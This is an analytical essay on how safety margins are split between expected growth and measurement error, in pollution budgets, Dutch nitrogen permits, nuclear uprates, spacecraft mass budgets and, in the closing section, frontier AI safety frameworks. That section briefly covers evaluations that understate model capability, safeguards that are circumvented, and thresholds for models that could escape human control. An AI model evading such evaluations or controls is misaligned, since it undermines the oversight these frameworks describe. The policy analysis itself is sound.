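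The confusion lies in treating doubt about the estimates as a reason to give vehicles a larger budget, as Baltimore's plan does. In the river example, uncertainty leads planners to allow sources less, 85 kilograms instead of 100. Baltimore's buffer protects the road plan from failing its test, but it does not protect the air from a mistake in the estimate. If a new model shows that existing traffic emits 20 per cent more than planners thought, the buffer lets the road plan pass, even though the extra pollution was in the air all along. Only the surplus that the state has not assigned can offset that pollution.

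The conformity test also cannot separate error from growth, because planners compare a single estimate with a single budget. A region could use all of a 20 per cent buffer for new highways in one round and have nothing left when planners adopt the next model. The notices for Washington, Klamath Falls and Baltimore are not evidence that this has happened, because none of them records how much of a margin planners have used or for which purpose.

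Baltimore's plan has the most serious confusion of the three because it would give traffic the whole visible surplus and justify this as a margin for uncertainty. Washington's plan also mixed growth with uncertainty, but it left most of its surplus unassigned. The "safety margin" in the Klamath Falls plan is a mislabeled growth reserve.

### The margin inside the air quality standard

The Clean Air Act requires an uncertainty margin at an earlier step, when EPA sets its health-based standards. The standards must protect the public with "an adequate margin of safety", which allows for gaps in the health science, such as doubt about how much ozone a child with asthma can safely breathe. Because this margin is part of the standard itself, a state cannot assign it to traffic.

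A plan still needs a margin for emissions even though the ozone standard already includes one for health. Suppose the evidence clearly shows harm at 85 parts per billion and EPA sets the standard at 75. If a poor traffic forecast lets ozone reach 79, the region has violated the standard, though the air is still below the level of proven harm. The forecasting error has also used up 4 of the 10 parts per billion meant to protect people if ozone is more harmful than the evidence shows. If it is in fact harmful at 78, people are breathing unsafe air.

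Using the health margin to cover errors in emissions models and traffic forecasts therefore leaves less protection against errors in the health science. EPA later judged that a stricter ozone standard was needed, and in 2015 it lowered the 2008 limit of 75 parts per billion to 70.

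## Dutch nitrogen permits issued against expected reductions

A US region can assign a conformity safety margin to traffic only if it expects to emit less than its plan allows. In 2015, by contrast, the Netherlands began allowing new nitrogen pollution around nature reserves that were already over their limits, because the government expected other pollution to fall. In May 2019, the country's highest administrative court ruled that this scheme, the Programmatic Approach to Nitrogen (PAS), could no longer be used to grant permits. The government now wants to exempt many small projects because its model cannot reliably calculate their effects.

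Nitrogen reaches these reserves through the air, as ammonia from manure and as nitrogen oxides from traffic and industry. It fertilises heaths, dunes and bogs, so a few fast-growing plants crowd out the rest. Each habitat has a critical deposition value, the yearly amount above which it risks damage. Dutch officials measure deposition in moles per hectare per year, and a mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams.

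### Growth room from a forecast

The programme combined cuts in nitrogen at the source with habitat restoration. Its 2015 decree relied on these measures and an existing downward trend in deposition, which the government expected would together leave space for farms, roads and industry to grow (Staatsblad, 2015). Staatscourant (2015) calls this space "deposition and development room".

A hypothetical hectare of heath illustrates the calculation. Its critical value is 1,400 moles of nitrogen a year, but it receives 1,800. Planners expect that amount to fall by 200 moles over the life of the programme, 120 from the trend and 80 from new measures. They allocate half of the expected fall, 100 moles, to new activities and leave the other half to help the heath recover.

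| Fall that actually happens | Deposition with no new activities | Deposition if new activities use all 100 moles |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| 50 | 1,750 | 1,850 |

If the forecast is right, the heath improves and the economy grows. If only half the expected fall happens, the heath is no better off than at the start, and if only a quarter happens, it is worse off. Timing adds to the risk because a new barn can emit its full share in its first year, while the reductions may take the whole programme.

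Unlike the river in the earlier example, the heath has no spare capacity, so planners are issuing permits against a nitrogen reduction that has not happened yet. The 100 moles of that reduction they leave unallocated are meant to restore the habitat, but they are also the only margin for error in the forecast.

Larger projects received a share of the programme's room in their permits. A minister confirmed in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of parliament, that the government had reserved some for priority projects such as Lelystad Airport. Small projects did not need a permit. Those that contributed less than 0.05 moles were fully exempt, and businesses that contributed between 0.05 and 1 mole only had to notify the authorities.

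A development plan near the protected site of Kennemerland-Zuid shows how officials used development room. According to a May 2018 report, the plan would add 0.99 moles a year to one hexagon, a cell on the model's map. The Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, later recounted that the report had concluded the plan was feasible because room had been available on 4 May.

### What the courts required

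Environmental groups had challenged permits for livestock farms, and in May 2017 the Raad van State asked the EU Court of Justice whether the programme was compatible with the Habitats Directive, the EU law that protects these reserves. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case* notes that deposition at the sites already exceeded the critical load.

Under Article 6(3) of the directive, an authority may permit a project that could significantly affect a protected site only after an assessment gives certainty that the project will not harm the site's natural characteristics. The authority has that certainty when no reasonable scientific doubt remains.

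In its judgment of 7 November 2018, the EU Court accepted that a government could assess a total amount of deposition in advance and then divide it among projects, provided the overall assessment left no more doubt than a separate assessment of each farm would. The government could count a measure's benefits only if they were certain at the time of the assessment. Backes and Petersen (2026), in *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid*, draw from the judgment the practical rule that both the measures and the reductions they bring must be certain before the increases they offset can occur.

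A forecast that deposition on the invented heath will probably fall by 200 moles would therefore not justify issuing permits for 100. Neither court expressed the required certainty as a percentage, so the requirement cannot be compared directly with the 93.3 per cent confidence in the river example. But a planner who expects a measure to work but has no proof would clearly fail the test.

Boerenbusiness' *PAS does not comply with European directive* (2018) reported that the EU Court's judgment had left about 200 pending permits in doubt. The headline overstated the ruling, because the Court set the test and left the Dutch court to apply it.

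On 29 May 2019, the Raad van State found that the programme's assessment had not given certainty that the sites would escape harm. Authorities could therefore no longer allocate development room in a permit, as the court explains in a later ruling, *Uitspraak 201709226/2/R2*. According to *The impact of the Division's PAN decision*, an article by the Dutch law firm Stibbe, the court also declared key provisions non-binding, including the one on limit values.

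Pending applications that relied on the programme thus lost their legal basis, as did the room reserved for Lelystad Airport. Provincie Zuid-Holland told its elected members in *Beantwoording Statenvragen 3517 D66-GL-PvdD* (2019) that the exemptions for notified activities, manuring and grazing were also no longer valid. Businesses that had followed the rules by notifying the authorities turned out to need a permit they did not have. In February 2026 an appeal court found that the state had acted unlawfully towards these businesses and might owe them damages, according to a motion in the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate.

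The rulings depended on what the government could know when it granted room for more nitrogen deposition, so they do not settle whether the expected reductions later occurred. They also depended on an unusually strict law, and a programme like the Dutch one might have met EPA's requirement of "reasonable assurance" for cuts in farm runoff. The Dutch case shows what can happen to permit holders when a government allows growth before the expected reductions occur and a court later rejects the forecast, but one case cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

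### A floor under the model

Dutch law requires applicants to calculate nitrogen deposition with the AERIUS Calculator model. The model covers deposition up to 25 kilometres from a source, and officials treat any result below 0.005 moles (0.07 grams) of nitrogen per hectare per year as zero.

A government advisory committee acknowledged in 2020 that the model's uncertainty was far larger than 0.005 moles. It recommended keeping the low value anyway, because many small additions could otherwise add up to a large increase.

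Arthur Petersen, a professor at University College London, proposed raising the floor to 1 mole, or 14 grams. In an expert opinion for the government, he argued that instruments cannot reliably detect a smaller contribution, so nobody can causally link it to a particular source. By January 2026 the plan was to round results to whole moles. Anything under 0.5 moles would then count as zero, making the new floor a hundred times higher than the present one.

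The plan near Kennemerland-Zuid, at 0.99 moles, would fall below a floor of 1 mole but above one of 0.5. If officials rounded to whole moles, they would count it as 1.

The case for a higher floor is that a permit decision should not depend on a number with no scientific meaning. If the model cannot establish whether a barn causes any deposition on a heath 20 kilometres away, refusing the barn a permit because of the deposition it calculates there looks arbitrary. There is also a legal precedent, since the Raad van State accepted the model's 25-kilometre limit in April 2023 although nitrogen travels further. The parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s* (Boomsma, 2026) claims broad scientific agreement that officials should not use results below 0.5 moles.

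The Raad van State (2025) was much more sceptical when the government asked for its advice. It pointed out that deposition too small to measure can still exist, and that a model can estimate it reasonably well. It called the proposed floor vulnerable and thought it far from certain that a court would uphold it.

*De casus voor een ondergrens van 1 mol/ha/jaar voor stikstofdeposities* (2025), a paper by EIB, a research institute for the construction industry, replied that the advice was inconsistent and omitted points needed for a fair assessment. The industry would benefit from the floor, but that does not make the criticism wrong.

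Much of the disagreement depends on which question a judge asks. According to Backes, a law professor at Utrecht University, and Petersen, a judge might ask whether anyone can attribute the deposition to this particular project. If no one can, there is nothing to assess or add up. Or the judge might ask whether anyone can rule out that the project, together with others, harms the site, in which case uncertainty counts against the project. Although Petersen proposed the floor, they both consider it impossible to predict which approach a court will take.

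Whether the exemption is called a calculation floor or a threshold also has legal consequences. A calculation floor is supposed to follow from the limits of the science, while a threshold is a policy choice to let small projects through. The government may set a threshold only if it has first assessed the total deposition from all the projects it exempts. It would not need that assessment for a floor, so it has a reason to describe the exemption as a limit on the calculation's precision. US states have a similar incentive when they label the capacity they hold back in water plans.

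### Two hundred projects that count as zero

Suppose that 200 new projects each add 0.4 moles a year to the invented heath. The true total is 80 moles, or 1.1 kilograms of nitrogen, which is 40 per cent of the improvement that planners expected. If each project's result is rounded to a whole mole, the official total is zero. Under the present floor, 200 projects could add a total of at most 1 mole uncounted.

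The uncertainty in each figure does not justify treating it as zero. Suppose the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4 moles, as large as the estimate itself. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 0.4 × √200, or about 5.7 moles. The estimate for a single project is then very uncertain, but the total is fairly well known, at about 80 moles, give or take 6.

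Errors may be related. If the model overestimates every contribution by a factor of two, the true total is 40. The model might also be wrong about where the nitrogen lands, in which case this heath receives less and another place more. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 80, but neither makes zero the best estimate.

Rounding can also work against applicants. Ten projects of 0.6 moles each would count as 10 moles instead of 6. The rounding errors would largely cancel out if contributions were spread evenly above and below half a mole, but the floor gives applicants a reason to stay just under that mark. A farmer whose new barn would add 0.8 moles could build it in two stages of 0.4, and both would count as zero unless officials treated them as one project.

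Two hundred projects affecting the same hectare is an extreme case. A study for the Dutch provinces, which Backes and Petersen cite, projected that a higher floor would raise average deposition only very slightly and would not raise the forecast for 2030. It also projected that contributions could add up to a meaningful amount locally, mainly because of livestock farms that already hold rights to keep more animals and that only the nitrogen rules prevent from expanding.

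PBL (2025), the Dutch environmental assessment agency, also expected deposition to rise in some places under a floor of 1 mole, or at least to fall more slowly. It argued that the state would then have to prevent the damage, because nobody could hold individual businesses responsible. Provincie Gelderland estimated in one scenario that a higher floor would remove the permit requirement for about 80 per cent of applications.

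Officials would also have trouble tracking the growth. Projects below the floor need neither a permit nor a notification, so officials would have no public ledger like the Columbia River's. Monitoring could show that total deposition had risen, but not how much of the rise came from exempt projects.

A government could respect the model's limits by no longer attributing tiny amounts to individual farms, and still estimate how much all exempt projects together are likely to add each year. It would then budget for that growth separately, by capping it or offsetting it with cuts elsewhere. Backes and Petersen recommend something close to this. The extra measures, such as a falling emissions ceiling for livestock farms, would have to rule out any local or regional increase. If the government later dropped them to save money, it would put the floor at risk.

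### The plan for July 2027

As of early December 2026, the floor of 0.005 moles still applies, and no court appears to have ruled on the higher one. In a June letter, the agriculture ministry's Directoraat Generaal Landelijk Gebied en Stikstof (2026) promised a legally sound floor by the fourth quarter of 2027. On 3 November, the government brought the deadline forward to 1 July 2027.

Rijksoverheid's official announcement, *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), presents the floor as a way to issue more permits, especially for housing, and to help businesses that had relied on notification. The government's stated reason for wanting the floor is therefore growth, although the legal argument for it is about the model's precision.

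The announcement also requires the government to first finalise its emission targets and package of measures, and to put into law both the rules for zones around vulnerable nature and "control measures" against regional increases in deposition. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil kleine stikstofuitstoot eerder vergunningvrij* (2026) reports that the agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, wants to prevent large numbers of small projects from getting approval one after another, and to stop the numbers of goats, calves and beef cattle from rising. Legal experts quoted there fear that a court will reject the floor anyway, while the minister expects the conditions to deal with the legal risks.

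The control measures were still unfinished in November. A ministerial letter of 17 November, published in 1848.nl's *Verzamelbrief moties, toezeggingen, en verzoeken LVVN-commissie* (2026), describes frequent talks with the provinces over the summer about how to design them. Three days later, Nieuwe Oogst's *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026) reported that the cabinet had set three hard conditions and could introduce the floor only if it met them in time.

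The timetable may revive the problem that ended the 2015 programme. The government plans its first check on progress towards the targets in early 2028, and provinces have until September 2028 to submit their own plans for the zones. The floor would already be in use by then. In its 2025 advice, the Raad van State considered a floor defensible only once the government had carried out an effective package of nature restoration, but Backes and Petersen think some of the accompanying measures could follow later, provided the government has set aside the money and the reductions are certain to arrive before the increases.

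A court will probably have to decide between these views in an enforcement case, after someone asks the authorities to act against a business operating without a permit. If the court rejects the floor, that business will be in the same position as those that relied on notification before 2019.

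## Engineering budgets that keep separate accounts

The Dutch government wants to exempt small projects because its model is too imprecise to assess them. US nuclear regulators apply the opposite logic and let a plant raise its output if it can show that it now measures its power more precisely. Spacecraft engineers list growth and uncertainty on separate lines in the mass budget.

### More power from a better meter

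Every US power reactor has a licensed limit on the heat it may produce. Its operator must show that the emergency cooling system could cope if a major pipe broke. From 1974, the standard method for showing this assumed that the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its limit when the pipe broke, in case the instruments read low.

Operators calculate a reactor's heat partly from the flow of feedwater, the water the plant turns into steam. Most plants measured that flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe where the pressure drop indicates the flow. In the 1990s, manufacturers began offering nuclear plants ultrasonic meters that they said were more accurate. The Comanche Peak plant in Texas obtained an exemption from the 2 per cent rule on this basis in 1999, and other operators wanted the same.

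The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore changed the rule. Its *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) lets an operator assume less than 102 per cent, though never less than 100, if it demonstrates that its measurement error is smaller. The rule does not itself raise any operator's limit, and each operator must still apply for a licence amendment and justify the new figure.

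Suppose a reactor has a limit of 3,000 megawatts of heat, and a new meter cuts the measurement error from 2 to 0.4 per cent:

| Megawatts of heat | Old meter | New meter |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed limit | 3,000 | 3,048 |
| Allowance for measurement error | 60 | 12 |
| Power assumed in the safety analysis | 3,060 | 3,060 |

Output rises by 1.6 per cent, and the power in the safety analysis stays the same. This is like reducing the river example's margin from 15 to 10 kilograms because measurements have improved.

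If the errors are normally distributed and each allowance equals two standard deviations, the true power has a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding 3,060 megawatts with either meter. But the safety of the change depends almost entirely on whether the new meter is as accurate as claimed. If it is no better than the old one, its allowance covers only 0.4 standard deviations, and the chance rises to 34.5 per cent.

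Fidlow (2026), in *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities*, counts 73 of these measurement-based increases among the 172 power increases, or uprates, that NRC has approved. The 73 added 3,456 megawatts of heat in total, enough for about 1,150 megawatts of electricity. Real cases follow the arithmetic closely, as at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. *Reactor Core Thermal Power Uncertainty*, a calculation by the plant's operator, Exelon, put the error at 0.35 per cent, down from 2 per cent, which leaves room for an increase of about 1.6 per cent. NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists a 1.6 per cent increase for each of the two Limerick reactors in April 2011.

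### What the 2 per cent was for

Before NRC released part of the allowance, it searched the records for why the allowance was 2 per cent and found no explanation. In their 1973 proposal, the staff had said the figure was for instrumentation error. The final rule said it was for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which could include other uncertainties, and nobody had recorded why the wording changed.

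The NRC concluded that the allowance had covered measurement alone. It asked the public whether other uncertainties should count, but only four utilities, a meter manufacturer and the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) commented. All six supported the proposal, and none had much reason to look for a second purpose for the allowance. If part of the 2 per cent was originally meant for something else, the uprates have been using that part for growth.

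The NRC's second argument makes this gap in the records less worrying. The agency estimated that an extra 1 per cent of power would make the fuel's metal casing about 15°F hotter at the peak of an accident. Experiments suggested that other cautious assumptions in the analysis added hundreds of degrees to the predicted temperature.

NEI suggested that an operator whose measurement error turned out to be above 2 per cent could offset the excess against cautious assumptions elsewhere in the analysis. NRC used the general caution in the method to justify changing the rule, but refused to let operators apply the method "piecemeal". An operator with a large error has to correct it, for instance by reducing power, or redo the whole analysis with a method that estimates every uncertainty realistically.

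### When the new meter was wrong

From about May 2000, Exelon, the operator of the two-reactor Byron plant in Illinois, used an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow to correct the readings of the plant's old venturi flow meters. Deposits can make a venturi overstate the flow, so a plant that relies on it may run below its licensed power. Exelon wanted to recover that lost output, not raise the limit, and this use of Crossflow did not require NRC review.

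By 2002, Byron's performance had raised doubts about whether the reactor was within its licensed power limit. An internal evaluation that October found that it was, although Exelon acknowledged that its own evaluator disagreed. The NRC asked Exelon for assurance in January 2003. Exelon's reply, *Byron Station, Unit 1, Licensed Thermal Power Limit Verification* (2003), put the ultrasonic meter's maximum error at 0.69 per cent and the venturi's at 1.07 per cent, and said the reactor was within its limit.

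The same letter reported a worrying discrepancy at Unit 1, where the two instruments differed by about 2.4 per cent, more than their stated errors combined. Deposits in the venturi could have explained the gap, but Exelon reported that years of repeated corrections had shown no change attributable to deposits.

In August 2003, a test at Unit 1 compared the meter on the main feedwater pipe with the sum of the meters on its four branches. The two readings differed by 1.572 per cent, but the test allowed at most 0.70 per cent. Exelon reduced power and stopped using the meters at Byron. Engineers then measured the flow independently with a radioactive tracer and found that the old venturis had been accurate.

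Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004) reports that Unit 1 had exceeded its licensed power limit by up to 2.62 per cent and Unit 2 by up to 1.88 per cent, possibly since May 2000. Noise in the pipes had distorted the ultrasonic signal, but after a tracer test Exelon considered this explanation incomplete. Exelon also blamed a "lack of questioning attitude".

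The error at Unit 2 used up nearly all of the 2 per cent allowance, and the one at Unit 1 exceeded it. Exelon calculated that the plant would still have met its safety criteria, even with another 2 per cent added for measurement error. If Unit 1 had already cut its allowance to 0.4 per cent to run at higher power, the same error would have put it 2.2 percentage points above the power assumed in its safety analysis, instead of 0.6. By NRC's rule of thumb, that would add about 33°F in an accident, which is small compared with the caution built in elsewhere.

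According to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), 30 US reactors were using Crossflow. Seventeen used it to recover lost output, as Byron did, and 13 used it to support an uprate that NRC had reviewed. The overpower cases that NRC (2007) later described were at plants using the meters without that review. This is some evidence that the review helped, but the reviewed plants relied on the same technology.

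NRC reviews did not always catch the problem either. In January 2004, NRC approved a measurement-based uprate for Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Westinghouse, which marketed the meter, then told the operator that possible inaccuracies ruled out the increase. The operator, which had not yet used the new limit, asked NRC to restore the old one, and NRC agreed in May.

NRC took much longer to suspend its general approval of Crossflow. NRC's internal staff note *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment* records that one branch had concluded by 13 January 2003 that Byron and its sister plant, Braidwood, were running above their limits. NRC did not suspend the approval until September 2007. Among other weaknesses, it found that the manufacturer had assumed that a laboratory calibration would hold in a working plant, and that nobody regularly checked the installed meters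 against a national standard.

The suspension covered only new uses. NRC expected plants that already relied on the meter to check that it still met their requirements, but did not ask them to report back because it considered the effect on safety small. Byron eventually got a measurement-based uprate in February 2014, when NRC approved 1.6 per cent for each reactor using a different manufacturer's meter.

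### Two lines for spacecraft mass

A spacecraft must be light enough for its rocket, and designs usually get heavier as engineers work out the details. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1811 (USAF)* (1991) required contractors to leave both the growth allowance and uncertainties out of a spacecraft's current mass, so that the reported figure described only the present design.

Each part of the budget is defined as in MacKenzie and Burgess (2016), who studied satellite mass growth for the US agency that runs spy satellites. The figures below come from *Mass Budget (3U Configuration)*, an online example for a satellite about the size of a loaf of bread.

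| Line | Grams | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mass | 2,180 | The latest design |
| Mass growth allowance | 187 | Growth expected because the design is immature |
| Predicted mass | 2,367 | The two lines above |
| Mass margin | 473 | Omissions and refined requirements |
| Total allocation | 2,840 | |

Engineers set the growth allowance part by part. In this budget, the allowance is 5.7 per cent for the structure and 13 per cent for the payload, the equipment that carries out the satellite's mission. The margin is a single amount for the whole satellite, 20 per cent of its predicted mass.

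The payload has a basic mass of 385 grams and an allowance of 50. If it ends up weighing 430 grams, the allowance covers the increase and the margin stays at 473 grams. If it weighs 480, it exceeds its predicted mass by 45 grams, and the margin falls to 428. A project manager who watches the margin will see that the payload has grown more than expected. With a single pool of 660 grams, the lighter payload would use 45 grams and the heavier one 95, and neither would look alarming.

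Reviewers need to compare the limit with predicted mass, and the Aerospace Corporation tells contractors to use it when they evaluate margins. If they used basic mass, the small satellite would seem to have 660 grams to spare instead of 473. *Mass Properties*, the corporation's checklist for reviewers, also includes a check of growth allowances at milestones from the decision to proceed to the last review before shipping. Beech (2013), of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, suggests showing basic and predicted mass over time, possible future changes, and how much of the mass engineers have estimated, calculated or weighed, preferably on one sheet.

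The boundary between the two accounts is slightly blurred. MacKenzie and Burgess assign design changes within the project's scope to the growth allowance and refinements of existing requirements to the margin. A heavier bracket needed to meet a tighter vibration requirement could arguably belong to either.

Engineers expect a satellite's predicted mass to rise as requirements mature, so a healthy project may use some of its mass margin. By launch, they can weigh the finished satellite, and any remaining margin no longer has to cover doubt about its mass. A river's uncertainty margin must keep covering doubt about how much pollution the river can absorb, because nobody can ever measure that capacity directly.

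The growth allowance also only partly matches a growth reserve. It corrects an estimate that engineers expect to be too low, as with the 170 extra valves in the National Research Council's example, and does not set aside room for new demands. An additional instrument would be a new demand on the satellite's mass, and a manager who used the margin to cover it would make the same mistake as an agency that allocates a river's margin to a factory.

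Finding out how often this happens requires records of actual growth, not just definitions. NASA engineers who reviewed the mass histories of past programmes, including the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and the Jupiter probe Juno, recommended expanding a database of such growth and thought they could add about 40 more spacecraft. A large database could show whether growth allowances match real growth or whether projects routinely rely on the margin as well. The engineers also wanted NASA to require the industry's standard, AIAA's *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2015), when it buys spacecraft.

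### Why these accounts are easier to keep

Reactors and satellites have advantages that a river lacks. Engineers can measure a reactor's heat and a satellite's mass directly, or nearly so, while a river's loading capacity comes from a model. One operator is responsible for everything a reactor produces, while many sources discharge into a river. Checks are also more frequent. Byron recalculated its flow correction at least every nine months, while Wisconsin's rules in the 1980s called for a review of each river's total load every five years.

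Even so, Byron may have run above its limit for three years. The repeated corrections did not reveal the error because they relied on the same faulty meter. A comparison between meters in different places, followed by a tracer test that used no ultrasound, exposed it. An agency that wants to shrink a river's margin because its model has improved would likewise need evidence from outside the model.

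Money also affects how hard people look. Exelon used the meter to recover lost output, and the NRC staff note describes the overpower problem as a limited safety concern but with "significant economic and political implications". None of this shows that anyone at Byron knowingly used up the margin. Evidence of deliberate use is stronger for project budgets, where the National Research Council found that managers rarely return leftover contingency funds.

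Most of the growth in reactor output has come from sources other than better measurement. Fidlow attributes 8,488 megawatts of heat, nearly two and a half times the total from better meters, to "stretch" uprates, which use the gap between a plant's operating limit and the higher limit its designers analysed. Those plants used design margin for growth openly, with NRC's approval, and often had to modify equipment. Reactor vendors now see potential for larger increases than any so far, but these would require changes to safety analysis rules, new fuel or core designs, and vendors' willingness to relax their own limits.

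Pressure to approve power increases is growing. A presidential order calls for 5 gigawatts of uprates by 2030. NRC's *Powering Up* anticipates applications for 30 reactors by then and sets much shorter target times for reviewing them. NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* describes December 2025 meetings where industry and NRC staff discussed streamlining reviews. Faster reviews are not necessarily worse, but the Crossflow problems took years to understand.

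Plants can now also get a measurement-based uprate without buying a new meter. NRC's *Data Validation and Reconciliation* describes a method that combines many existing plant measurements with their stated uncertainties to calculate the reactor's power more precisely. Comparing independent instruments could catch a fault like Byron's, but the result still depends on the stated uncertainties, and at Byron the stated error of 0.69 per cent was wrong.

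## How AI safety rules treat capability growth and measurement error

Spacecraft engineers put expected growth and uncertainty on separate budget lines. The European Union's safety code for advanced AI asks developers for a margin that covers both, as well as safeguards that stop working. The developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each treat growth and error differently in their own policies, but none gives a number for its buffer.

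In AI safety rules, growth mostly means that models become more capable after testing. This is narrower than its meaning in river pollution budgets, where a growth reserve makes room for new polluters. It is closer to a satellite gaining weight as engineers finish the design.

### One margin for three doubts

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

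Companies that sign the code agree to define tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do. Before releasing a model, they decide whether its risks are acceptable, and they have to include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must account for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment
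- the assessment itself, for example if testers did not draw out everything the model can do
- the safeguards, for example if someone gets around them or switches them off

The first is growth, and the second is measurement error. The third resembles the Lake Champlain problem, where the plan relied on phosphorus cuts that sources did not make.

Companies can keep the three separate. The report they must send to the EU's AI Office before a release has to give details of the "safety margins", in the plural, so a company could list an amount for each. But it could also describe one broad margin, because the code does not require a breakdown. Nor does the code prevent capability growth from using up room meant for measurement error. The margin may not be a number, since the Commission lets companies express risk in words such as "moderate".

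Suppose a company scores its models on a scale where an unacceptable tier starts at 100, and releases a model that scores 90. Staff chose the 10-point margin because they expected 6 points of improvement before the next test and thought the test might understate the model's ability by 4. The company then connects the model to new research tools, which raise its ability by 8 points. The model is now at 98 if the test was accurate, but at 102 if the test understated its ability by 4 points. If the company had recorded only the total margin of 10, it would have no reason to stop and check after the first 6 points of improvement.

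The company controls some of this growth. Outsiders may find better ways to use a model, but the company decides when to add a tool or issue an update, like a factory that grants its own permits.

The code also calls for a separate growth forecast, in which each company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, and explains its assumptions. Although the forecast concerns future models and the margin supports a decision about the present one, a company that can make this forecast has some of the information it needs to decide how much of its margin is for growth.

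CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must define it in advance, so they cannot adjust it just before a release. They can change their framework later if they log what changed and why. They must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, which amounts to notice rather than approval. In its draft memo on water plans, EPA accepted notice for releases from a growth reserve but wanted to approve any change to the margin.

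### What the companies' buffers are for

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each define capability thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer before a threshold | Alert thresholds set slightly earlier | Test scores that suggest a model may have reached the threshold | No fixed buffer; a written risk analysis |
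| Progress between tests | Main purpose of the alert thresholds | Early work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross | Expected acceleration counts towards one threshold |
| Tests that understate ability | More demanding tests | Results treated as a minimum | Left to the risk analysis |
| Who approves policy or safeguards | Governance bodies review policy updates | Company leaders decide on safeguards, with advice from a safety group | The board approves policy changes |

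Google comes closest to separating the allowance for capability growth from the allowance for measurement error. Its alert thresholds account for the chance that a model will reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so they are a buffer for growth. To avoid underestimating a model, Google tests it with extra computing power and supporting software, which gives a better idea of what others could do with it. But the separation is incomplete, because when Google reviews the risk that remains after safeguards for models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, it may consider later capability gains and safeguard failures together.

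Google may also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Suppose the critical level is a score of 100, the alert is at 90, and a model scores 91. If experts find that danger starts at 105, moving the alert to 95 keeps a 10-point buffer. If they find only that this model is harmless, and danger still starts at 100, the same move halves the buffer. Google says it aims to keep the buffer "appropriate", and it may tighten the alert threshold or test more often if progress speeds up.

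OpenAI emphasizes measurement error more. It treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. This reason partly mixes measurement error with capability growth, since a test may have been accurate for the tools available at the time. OpenAI does not specify how much to add to a test result. It plans for growth by starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally finding that it has.

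In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools, without waiting for a firm result. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September) that the model met the threshold for critical hacking ability.

OpenAI's caution proved justified here, even without a numerical margin. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a security incident, as well as the doubts about Astra, as a reason for a temporary slowdown, which included a two-week pause in one type of training. OpenAI also acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its 2025 framework and promised to revise it.

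Anthropic has no fixed buffer. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks. Its threshold for automated AI research includes an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Because an expected doubling counts, the company can cross this threshold before the rate has doubled.

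Anthropic is the clearest about who can change its policy. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls Google's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgment. In each case, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether enough room remains.

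### Faster progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

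At twice the pace, a buffer sized for six months of progress lasts three. Other estimates from the same assessment give different results:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | How long a six-month buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 times | 5.5 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 4.3 months |
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times | 3.2 months |
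| Highest result from other ways of analysing the data | 2.9 times | 2.1 months |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main benchmark estimate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to messier work. The results also do not directly measure dangerous abilities. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

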